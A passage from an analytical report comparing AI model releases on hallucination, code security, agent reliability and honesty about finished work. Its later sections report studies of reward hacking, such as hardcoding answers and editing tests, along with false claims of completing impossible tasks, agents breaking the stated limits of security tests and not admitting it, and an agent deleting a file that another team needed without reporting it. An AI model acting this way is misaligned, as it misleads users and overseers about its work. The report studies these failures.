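| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 39% | 88% | at least 54% |
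| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 50% | 23% |

The entries for GPT-5.1 are limits rather than exact figures. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, no model got more than 39% of the questions right, and GPT-5.1 was one of only three with a net score above zero, meaning more right answers than wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was therefore well below GPT-5's. GPT-5.5's rate was higher than GPT-5's, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports another increase for Sol, along with slightly better accuracy. Sol abstained or gave a partly correct answer on only about 3% of all questions.

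Astra broke with this pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 37% to about 19%. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 92%, the gain in accuracy would have lowered that share only to about 34%. The other 15 points came from Astra declining to answer more often. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 23% of Astra's answers were wrong, compared with 39% of Sol's.

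The OpenAI figures come from different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5 at high, but ran Sol and Astra at max, a higher setting introduced later. The comparison between Sol and Astra is therefore the most reliable in the OpenAI series.

Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern from a lower starting point. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by about ten points, but the hallucination rate also rose, and the share of questions answered incorrectly barely changed. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that the rate then fell from 61% to 36%, with no change in accuracy, because the model attempted 70% of the questions instead of 82%.

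Opus 4.7 seems to have withheld mostly answers that would have been wrong. It attempted 12 fewer questions in every 100 than Opus 4.6, which was right on a little over half of the questions it attempted. If Opus 4.7 had skipped those 12 at random, it would have lost about seven correct answers, but it lost almost none. New knowledge could also have made up for some lost answers, though that is a less simple explanation.

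Google's results show that the published rate can mislead when read alone. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* stressed that hallucination rates remained high, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Yet out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered at least 14 more correctly. That left fewer questions for it to get wrong, so it gave about 13 fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the next release instead lowered the rate to 50%, while accuracy stayed at about 53%.

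Later changes to the grading don't seem to have caused that drop. The two Gemini models had net scores of about 13 and 30 at release, and the page for the test by Jackson and colleagues later showed 16 and 33. Both scores rose three points without any change to the models, so the gap between them stayed at 17.

The revised test of October 2026 uses different questions, so its results need a separate comparison. On this version, Artificial Analysis reports hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Argon's net score was at most 46, so it cannot have answered more than about 49% correctly. Few users would consider Carbon worse, because it gave only slightly more wrong answers than Argon and at least ten more correct ones per 100 questions.

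### Summaries of a supplied document

A model can also invent things when it has been given the correct information. Vectara, which sells document search software, has tested this since 2023 by asking models to summarise a text and using another model to look for statements that the text doesn't support. Its hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain such a statement.

When summarizing Vectara's original set of mostly short news articles, the best model in late 2023 had a hallucination rate of about 3%, and one of Google's had a rate of 27%. By early 2025, OpenAI's and Google's ordinary models had reached 1% or 2%. Then o3, a reasoning model, scored 6.8%, several times GPT-4o's rate. GPT-5 later scored 1.4%. As on PersonQA, o3 was more capable but hallucinated more, though here it could not have been guessing at facts it had never learned, because the articles supplied them.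 A model trained to reason its way to an answer may add inferences that are absent from the text, even if they are true.

In November 2025 Vectara introduced a larger test set with much longer documents, including legal, medical and technical ones. GPT-5's hallucination rate was above 10% on this set, compared with 1.4% on the old one, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. The same GPT-5 model was tested on both sets, so its rate rose because the documents were harder. This suggests that the very low rates on the old set applied to an easy task and overstated how reliably the models could summarize a long document such as a contract.

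### Why the rates zigzag

A scoring rule determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and takes away *k* points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero whenever

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, *k* is zero and the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should be at least 75% sure. Successful training that rewards correct answers but treats errors and abstentions alike will produce a model that never abstains, and o3's SimpleQA results look like those of such a model.

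A model of any size will lack some facts, because many facts follow no pattern that it could learn from text. Post-training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but most leaderboards give wrong answers and abstentions the same score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not help much while leaderboards score this way.

The incentive is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers choose their own training rewards regardless of what public tests measure. OpenAI had already built a smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, that abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions. Yet Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 after publishing its argument in 2025, had a hallucination rate of 92%. Either abstention was a low priority for OpenAI's main models, or it was hard to teach without making them worse in some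 other way.

Abstaining more often can lower accuracy, because a model that abstains whenever it is at all uncertain will withhold many correct answers. The extreme case on the original AA-Omniscience is MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model to which Jackson and colleagues assign the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small presumably knows very little, and it reaches 1% by hardly ever answering. But Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Astra cut their rates without losing accuracy, so their predecessors must have been guessing far more than their knowledge justified.

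Other training can make models hallucinate more. Anthropic left out some of the fine-tuning on business tasks for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, and this was at least part of why the model became more honest. If training a model to be useful at work makes it less willing to admit ignorance, customer demand for useful models can raise the hallucination rate, even though the same customers complain about hallucinations.

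Health answers pose a similar problem, because a good doctor often asks questions before giving advice. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked users for much less context than GPT-5.2 did and handled conversations with missing information less well. Its score still rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on the version of the test that used only criteria physicians had agreed on, because it did better when it already had enough information. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem, though the model's scores fell slightly on the other two versions.

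Artificial Analysis has changed the incentive on its own leaderboard. Its current overall index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A fall in the hallucination rate as large as Astra's would add about two points to a model's index, while a four-point gain in accuracy would add 0.4. Two points matter in a ranking where Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first in September, so abstaining is now one of the easier ways for a model to move up.

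### Do buyers reward abstention?

Whether a customer should prefer a model that abstains more depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the revised AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model, and about 22% wrongly. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gives about nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable is therefore the better choice of the two if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may well be true for a programmer who can test a suggestion at once, but is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist.

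Customers also have to notice the errors. An abstention is always visible and can be annoying, while a wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody checks. Suppose a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, which makes Carbon clearly the better product. A user who catches only one error in five will perceive the average harm of a wrong answer as 0.4 times the benefit of a right one, instead of twice, and will choose Fable. Hallucinating on unfamiliar subjects can therefore help a product attract users, even though no user wants hallucinations.

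Businesses have more reason to check for hallucinations. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a version of its legal test that compares each finished document with its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is direct evidence that at least one commercial buyer of models treats false statements as a very serious failure.

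The AA-Omniscience results now fit much less well than they did a year ago with the idea that business customers are the main force behind lower hallucination rates. If they were, models from companies that depend on business customers should hallucinate less. In the first results, Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, had the three lowest rates among the models tested. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 models have the two lowest rates on the revised test, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 works out at about 70% on either version. Fable belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so it is not a simple successor to Opus 4.7, but Anthropic sells it to the same kind of customer.

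Sales offer little help, because no release changed only how often the model abstained. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) as Sol, and Artificial Analysis also found it better at several kinds of office and programming work. A company might have switched to Astra for any of these improvements. OpenAI itself put little emphasis on the reduction in hallucination, and none of the seven main points in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra concerns factual errors.

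User behaviour does affect OpenAI's products more directly. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 used a router to choose the fast model or the reasoning model for each question. OpenAI trained the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two signals can penalise an error only if the user notices it, and they may also penalise a model for saying that it doesn't know.

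The timing suggests that measurement drove the improvement at least as much as customer demand did. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and hallucination rates fell sharply at Google in February 2026, at Anthropic in April and at OpenAI in September. People had complained about invented facts for years before that, but a prominent ranking that penalised them was new. A public test does not lower rates automatically, since the rate for OpenAI's Sol rose after the test had been available for eight months.

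On everyday questions with search, the error rate fell most with GPT-5, for which OpenAI had made factual accuracy a training goal. On questions answered from memory, wrong answers fell at all three companies between 2025 and 2026, at first mainly because the models could answer more questions correctly and later because they guessed less. The rate of guessing rose from o1 to o3, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5.5 to Sol, although accuracy also improved each time. Customers would have seen steady progress on questions the models could answer, but the increases in guessing affected people who asked about things the models couldn't answer, and they were the least likely to notice the errors.

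## Broken code, unreliable agents and insecure code

Code shows the effect of visibility more clearly than factual questions do, because people notice some faults in a program much sooner than others. If the program does not compile (the computer cannot turn it into something that runs), the programmer finds out within seconds. People usually notice wrong results when they use the program, and security holes much later, if at all. If the market-correction view is right, compile errors should have declined most and security holes least.

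### Code that works

Errors that stop code from compiling have almost disappeared. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) puts the share of AI-written code with valid syntax at about 50% in 2023 and above 95% by early 2026. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) puts it at nearly 100%.

Models also write working code far more often than they used to. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the best models of early 2025 could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that top models solved more than 75% of real-world engineering tasks by the end of that year. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks, some of which required rebuilding thousands of lines of a program.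 Five of the agents passed the hidden functional tests on about 90% of the tasks.

These scores come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases on the same 119 short tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working code in a single attempt 69% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 94% of the time.

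Passing tests is a lower standard than getting code accepted into a project, because maintainers may reject a working patch that is verbose, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests did not cover. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68% to measure it against the human baseline. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

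Maintainers' approval may also have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches. The models are also old now, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which a professional developer would notice but someone who only runs the program would not. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict. Project members write them to check one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

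### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An average success rate does not show whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

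Their reliability score is the average of three others, each between 0 and 1:

- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for results is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.
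- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers reword the instructions, rearrange the data or make its tools fail.
- Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It equals 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks the 15 agents by overall reliability. The lowest and highest compare as follows.

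| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 75% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in reliability, and part of that may come from differences in accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91 for predictability, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75. The reliability improvement not due to accuracy may therefore be even smaller than the overall scores suggest.

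Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability rose only a little, mostly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Agents' average confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Newer agents broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. On the tracker, the lowest-ranked agent breaks no rules in 67% of tasks, and the highest-ranked in 98%.

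This result suits Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, but they and Rabanser chose their metrics before running the experiments, which limits the room for bias. They have also corrected an error in their consistency formula and blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, and the main finding still held. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, the three acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability within three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

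Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Slow progress on such a common complaint counts against the market-correction view, unless consistency is unusually hard to improve. It may be, since larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained models to state their confidence accurately and follow rules, but have not yet trained them to be consistent. Outsiders can't check this because the companies keep their training methods secret.

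### Veracode's flat line

Veracode's series is the best-known evidence that security has not improved. Each of its 80 tasks gives a model an unfinished function and a comment describing what the function should do. The model can complete it securely or insecurely, and the instructions do not mention security. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Veracode checks the completed code with its own scanner, which looks for insecure patterns without running the code.

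In Veracode's first report, in 2025, 55% of the completed tasks were free of the flaw being tested for. By July 2026, after four rounds of tests on more than 100 models, the figure was 56%. The rates differ widely among the four flaws.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Secure, spring 2026 | Secure, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Alter a database command | 82% | 83% |
| Weak cryptography | Break the encryption | 86% | 87% |
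| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in a program's log | 13% | 12% |

A model that always avoided SQL injection and weak cryptography but never avoided the other two flaws would score 50%. Six of the 11 models that Veracode added in July scored between 50% and 53%. The flat line therefore depends heavily on the choice of flaws, because models have little room left to improve on two of them and have made almost no progress on the others. Each flaw has the same number of tasks, but the July rates in the table average 49%, not 56%, probably because Veracode calculated them over a larger set of models that includes older ones.

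Secure rates also differ by language. In the spring update, they were 58% for C# and 57% for JavaScript. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) gives the July rates as 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Java has improved more clearly than any other language but still has the lowest rate. Veracode hypothesizes that this is because models learned from millions of lines of Java written before modern security practices.

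OpenAI's reasoning models are the main exception. The GPT-5 models with extended reasoning scored 70–72%, and GPT-5.5 led the July round with 68%. Reasoning models from all companies averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, scored only 52%, according to a Veracode executive in TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. OpenAI sold both versions of GPT-5 at the same time, so the difference more likely comes from reasoning, or from training specific to the reasoning models, than from customer pressure. The drop in the top score from 72% to 68% is within the margin of error, which is about 10 points for a score on 80 tasks.

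Veracode sells tools that find and fix these flaws, so it benefits from alarming results. The Next Web points out that Veracode tests models alone, without the review that many companies would add before using the code. Pattern-matching scanners can also miss many flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a study in which a different scanner found the target flaw in 18% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%.

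### Tests that attack the program

Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided the scanner problem by running each program and attacking it. They used CWEval, a public benchmark covering 31 types of flaw in five languages, and had each model write 100 programs per task without any security instruction. The table shows what share of all programs worked but failed the attack test. The figures for GPT-5 and the two older Gemini models are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

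| Release | Working but insecure, of all programs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% |
| GPT-5 | about 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% |

OpenAI's rate fell by more than half, but all of the improvement came with GPT-5. Google's rate fell from about 45% to 30% when only working programs are counted. Its overall rate looks almost as flat as Veracode's line because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more working programs than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and so had more chances to write an insecure one. For Anthropic, Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, which found a significant improvement across four Claude Sonnet releases on the same benchmark.

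The attack tests therefore support only part of Veracode's conclusion. Log injection remained close to its maximum in every model family, but cross-site scripting fell to zero in OpenAI's main model and dropped substantially in Google's. Some of this progress may not be real, because CWEval predates most of the models and its tasks may have entered their training data. Even so, *SecReason* (2026) reports that between 13% and 36% of the working code from the current reasoning models it covers was insecure on CWEval.

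New releases also introduced flaws that earlier ones had avoided. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst types of flaw. In one task, earlier models wrote code that searched for the user's exact text. The newest main models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the text as a search pattern, which is more flexible but lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer.

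Results are much worse on larger tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* that an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions to 57% of 186 feature requests, but secure ones to only 11.8%. Claude Fable 5 did best on the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, producing solutions that were both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 24.7%, although 89% of its solutions worked.

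Both sets of tasks come from places where programmers had already introduced a vulnerability, so they show how models handle known pitfalls, not how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure. Wu's team also favoured difficult cases. The team includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group, but Qwen's model ranked only in the middle of those tested.

*BaxBench* (2025), a test in which models write the server side of a web application, found that even leading models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a small run from October 2026 in which 26 of 28 applications worked, and 17 of those 26 were also secure. That looks like progress, but the run used only one programming framework and too few applications to measure it well.

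### Neglect or difficulty?

Security may lag because buyers cannot see the flaws or because secure code is harder to write. Asking models for secure code helps separate these explanations, because the request should improve security a lot if models already have the skill but do not use it by default, and very little if they lack the skill.

Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22% to 38% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21% to 38% for GLM-5.3. It rose by only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest of the six at writing working code. The share of tasks with working code hardly changed, so about 53% of Sol's working programs were secure, up from 28%.

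Earlier studies found much smaller effects. Zhao and colleagues could not solve the problem by adding hints about vulnerabilities to the feature requests. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, found that asking for security lowered the rate of vulnerable programs only from 74.2% to 71.7% across seven models. The tests differ too much to show that models have since become more responsive to such prompts. But DeepSeek's result and the older ones would make sense if a model needs a certain level of skill before a reminder can help.

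Models can also recognise many of the flaws in code they write. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 provably vulnerable pieces of code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. This result is only suggestive, because a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored higher. Sol scored 76% for finding and patching security bugs on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), although finding a vulnerability that is known to exist is easier than anticipating one.

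Veracode blames both weak incentives and difficulty. It argues that cross-site scripting and log injection require a model to follow user input through many lines or files. That difficulty does not explain the log injection failures that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected. Those programs were short functions that wrote the user's message to the log unchanged, and the fix was a single step to remove line breaks.

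Defaults seem to matter more in such cases. Among working programs that had to check a digital signature, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python, where the standard tool requires the programmer to choose an algorithm. Warning the model about relevant flaws can have a similar effect. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model wrote safe C++ code 94% of the time with guidance on relevant flaws, and 14% with guidance on random ones.

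Some flaws do look hard to prevent. Even with the reminder, the models Wu and colleagues tested almost never protected private information or stopped a server from contacting forbidden addresses. The task descriptions did not say which data were private or which addresses were forbidden, so a human programmer might have had to ask.

Competition between coding products seems to have improved the functionality of code more than its security. Endor Labs, another security company, tested GPT-5.5 in two of these products for its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In OpenAI's Codex, 62.6% of the model's solutions worked and 22.4% were secure. In Cursor, a rival product, 84.9% worked and 24.0% were secure. Within Codex, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the secure share by 0.6 percentage points.

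In the tests by Wu and colleagues, secure programs usually took a model about as many steps as insecure ones. Sol ran in Codex with OpenAI's default instructions, which OpenAI could change. Adding one sentence to them might have nearly doubled Sol's rate of secure programs on these tasks, while lowering its rate of working programs by 1.5 points. The change might have other drawbacks, such as more complicated code, but AI developers seem to be neglecting insecure code rather than profiting from it.

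## False reports of finished work and cheating

When an agent reports unfinished work as done, the user usually finds out, but later than they would notice code that crashes. People delegate long tasks partly to avoid checking them, and some false reports are about steps that leave no trace in the result.

An agent can also cheat by passing the check for success without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives two examples from programming: writing the expected answers straight into the program, and editing the file that contains the tests. An agent that has cheated tends to report the task as complete, which makes the report false. An agent can also claim success after doing nothing.

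### How training can teach a model to fake success

In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. For programming, the grader is often a set of automated tests. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design these tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Developers have encountered this problem more often as they have used reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

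A simplified calculation shows what the grader has to get right. Suppose a model faces a task that it cannot do. Admitting this earns *h* points. Faking success earns one point if it fools the grader, which happens with probability *g*, and loses *k* points otherwise. Faking then earns *g* − *k*(1 − *g*) on average, so training favours honesty only if

*g* < (*h* + *k*) / (1 + *k*)

If a model gets no points for admitting that it didn't finish a task and loses none when the grader catches it faking, training favours faking however rarely it works. If the admission gets half a point, honesty scores better on average as long as fakes fool the grader less than half the time.

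OpenAI used this remedy in the GPT-5 training described earlier, when it rewarded the model for admitting that something essential was missing. The remedy is harder to apply to ordinary work. If success earned one point, admitting failure half a point and a failed attempt zero, the model would score higher by giving up on any task where its chance of success was below half. A developer therefore needs to know which tasks are impossible, which is easy only when it has built the obstacle itself.

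Models would probably still cheat even if they understood instructions better. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The models could tell that users did not want this, and they rejected such strategies when METR asked about them. Greater capability alone is therefore a weaker explanation for a drop in cheating than for a drop in broken code.

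### Deception in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has published the longest series on false reports, which it includes in a broader category called deception. It calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Examples include inventing a tool's output, falsely claiming to work in the background, and sounding more certain than the model's reasoning justifies. OpenAI also counts fabricated facts and citations, so the measure overlaps with hallucination.

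OpenAI estimates how often this happens in ordinary use by having another model read the written reasoning behind a large sample of ChatGPT responses. It also runs tests with deliberate obstacles. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, adds to the figures published with GPT-5. Each entry below is the share of responses from a model's reasoning version that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

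| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Web questions with a broken browser | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Chart questions with the image missing | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |

The fall from 7.7% to 1.6% was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as only slightly less deceptive than GPT-5 in real conversations, so most of that fall reversed a rise that came with GPT-5.1.

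The change from o3 to GPT-5 looks more like lasting progress. Deception fell by 56% in ordinary conversations and by 64% to 90% in the three tests with obstacles. The obstacles resembled those in GPT-5's training, but the fall in ordinary conversations suggests that the training also reduced deception in situations it did not cover.

The monitor's mistakes affect these rates. On examples OpenAI had already sorted, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. False alarms could matter more in real traffic, where deception may be rarer than in that set. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses and caught 84% of deceptive ones, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5, a fall of 71% instead of 56%. False alarms at that rate could also account for much of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, if OpenAI changed the monitor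 in between.

Even 1.6% is about one response in 60, though OpenAI says some of the cases it counts are relatively minor. Users will eventually notice if promised background work never arrives, but they cannot tell that a confident answer omits doubts expressed in the model's reasoning unless they see that reasoning.

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on the obstacle tests, except the one with the broken browser. The highest figure in the table, 89%, comes from questions about missing images that also demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. A model that obeys this instruction cannot explain that it has no image. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions, which customers value, especially those who feed a model's output into another program. But the rate also rose, from 34% to 54%, when the format left room for an explanation, so the strict format accounts for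 only part of the problem.

OpenAI is less concerned about the rise in the coding test. Some of the tasks did not match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to build the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt instead of claiming success without trying. That seems fair, although a user who asked for a small change probably wouldn't want an entire new program.

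### Impossible tasks and overeager agents

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives models an impossible programming task and counts how often they claim to have completed it. According to its results in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, GPT-5.3 Codex made this false claim in 10% of samples and GPT-5.4 in 7%, but GPT-5.5 made it in 29%.

So large a jump would rarely happen by chance, even with as few as 50 samples per model. However, the samples appear to repeat a single task, so even a large number of them would show only how GPT-5.5 handles that task, not how it handles impossible tasks in general. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour, which makes a general decline in honesty less likely.

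OpenAI found a smaller change in the same direction when it compared the two models on simulated continuations of its staff's coding sessions, a method it later used for Sol and Astra. The simulation was realistic enough that a judge model could pick out the original session only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what it could change, and start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models had a 0.01% rate of serious misbehaviour, the third of four levels above zero.

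These faults may come from the same persistence that OpenAI advertises in GPT-5.5, which it introduces as a model that needs less guidance and "keeps going until it's done". Most customers want that persistence because an agent that stops at every difficulty saves them little time. But if an agent has learned to always deliver something, it can only deliver a false result when the task is impossible. If this is right, the commercial pressure that makes agents more useful can also make their reports less reliable, and customers would notice the added usefulness sooner.

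GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took far fewer unwanted actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office work and about half as many serious ones in simulated coding. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the initial mix of training text to the grading during reinforcement learning. Better grading should help because it lowers *g*, the chance that a fake earns a reward.

But an agent can avoid unwanted actions and still misreport its work. Astra also did much better than Sol in Apollo's simulated research task, which tests for falsifying data, a behavior closer to false reporting. That result is hard to interpret because Astra frequently commented on being tested.

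According to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, but a company that builds on the models directly would have to write similar instructions itself.

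### Cheating on security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network. The tasks require hacking, but only within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside those limits or breaks an explicit rule to reach its goal, whether or not the attempt works. A monitoring model reads the record of each run but may miss some attempts, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

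The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model cheated in 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Each of these rates has a margin of error of about 3 points, so there is no clear change across the three releases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

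GPT-5.5 thus did no worse than GPT-5.4 on these tasks, although it was four times as likely to claim success on Apollo's impossible task. The results are compatible because a model may break rules to find a real answer without being inclined to invent one. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

Customers cannot rely on questioning an agent to find out whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but the customer receives the same false assurance either way. AISI also warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so the detected rate could stay level or fall while customers become worse off.

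An independent check works better than asking the agent. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of catching cheating on programming problems: extra tests hidden from the agent, a model acting as judge, and a search for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. A business with many agents could run a similar judge on the agents' work, find a fault that individual users miss, and take the evidence to its supplier.

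Longer jobs give models more chances to take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step jobs, some of them chained together to simulate longer work. The possible shortcuts include skipping a verification step, which a customer would find especially hard to notice if the final answer were right.

### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another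 team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
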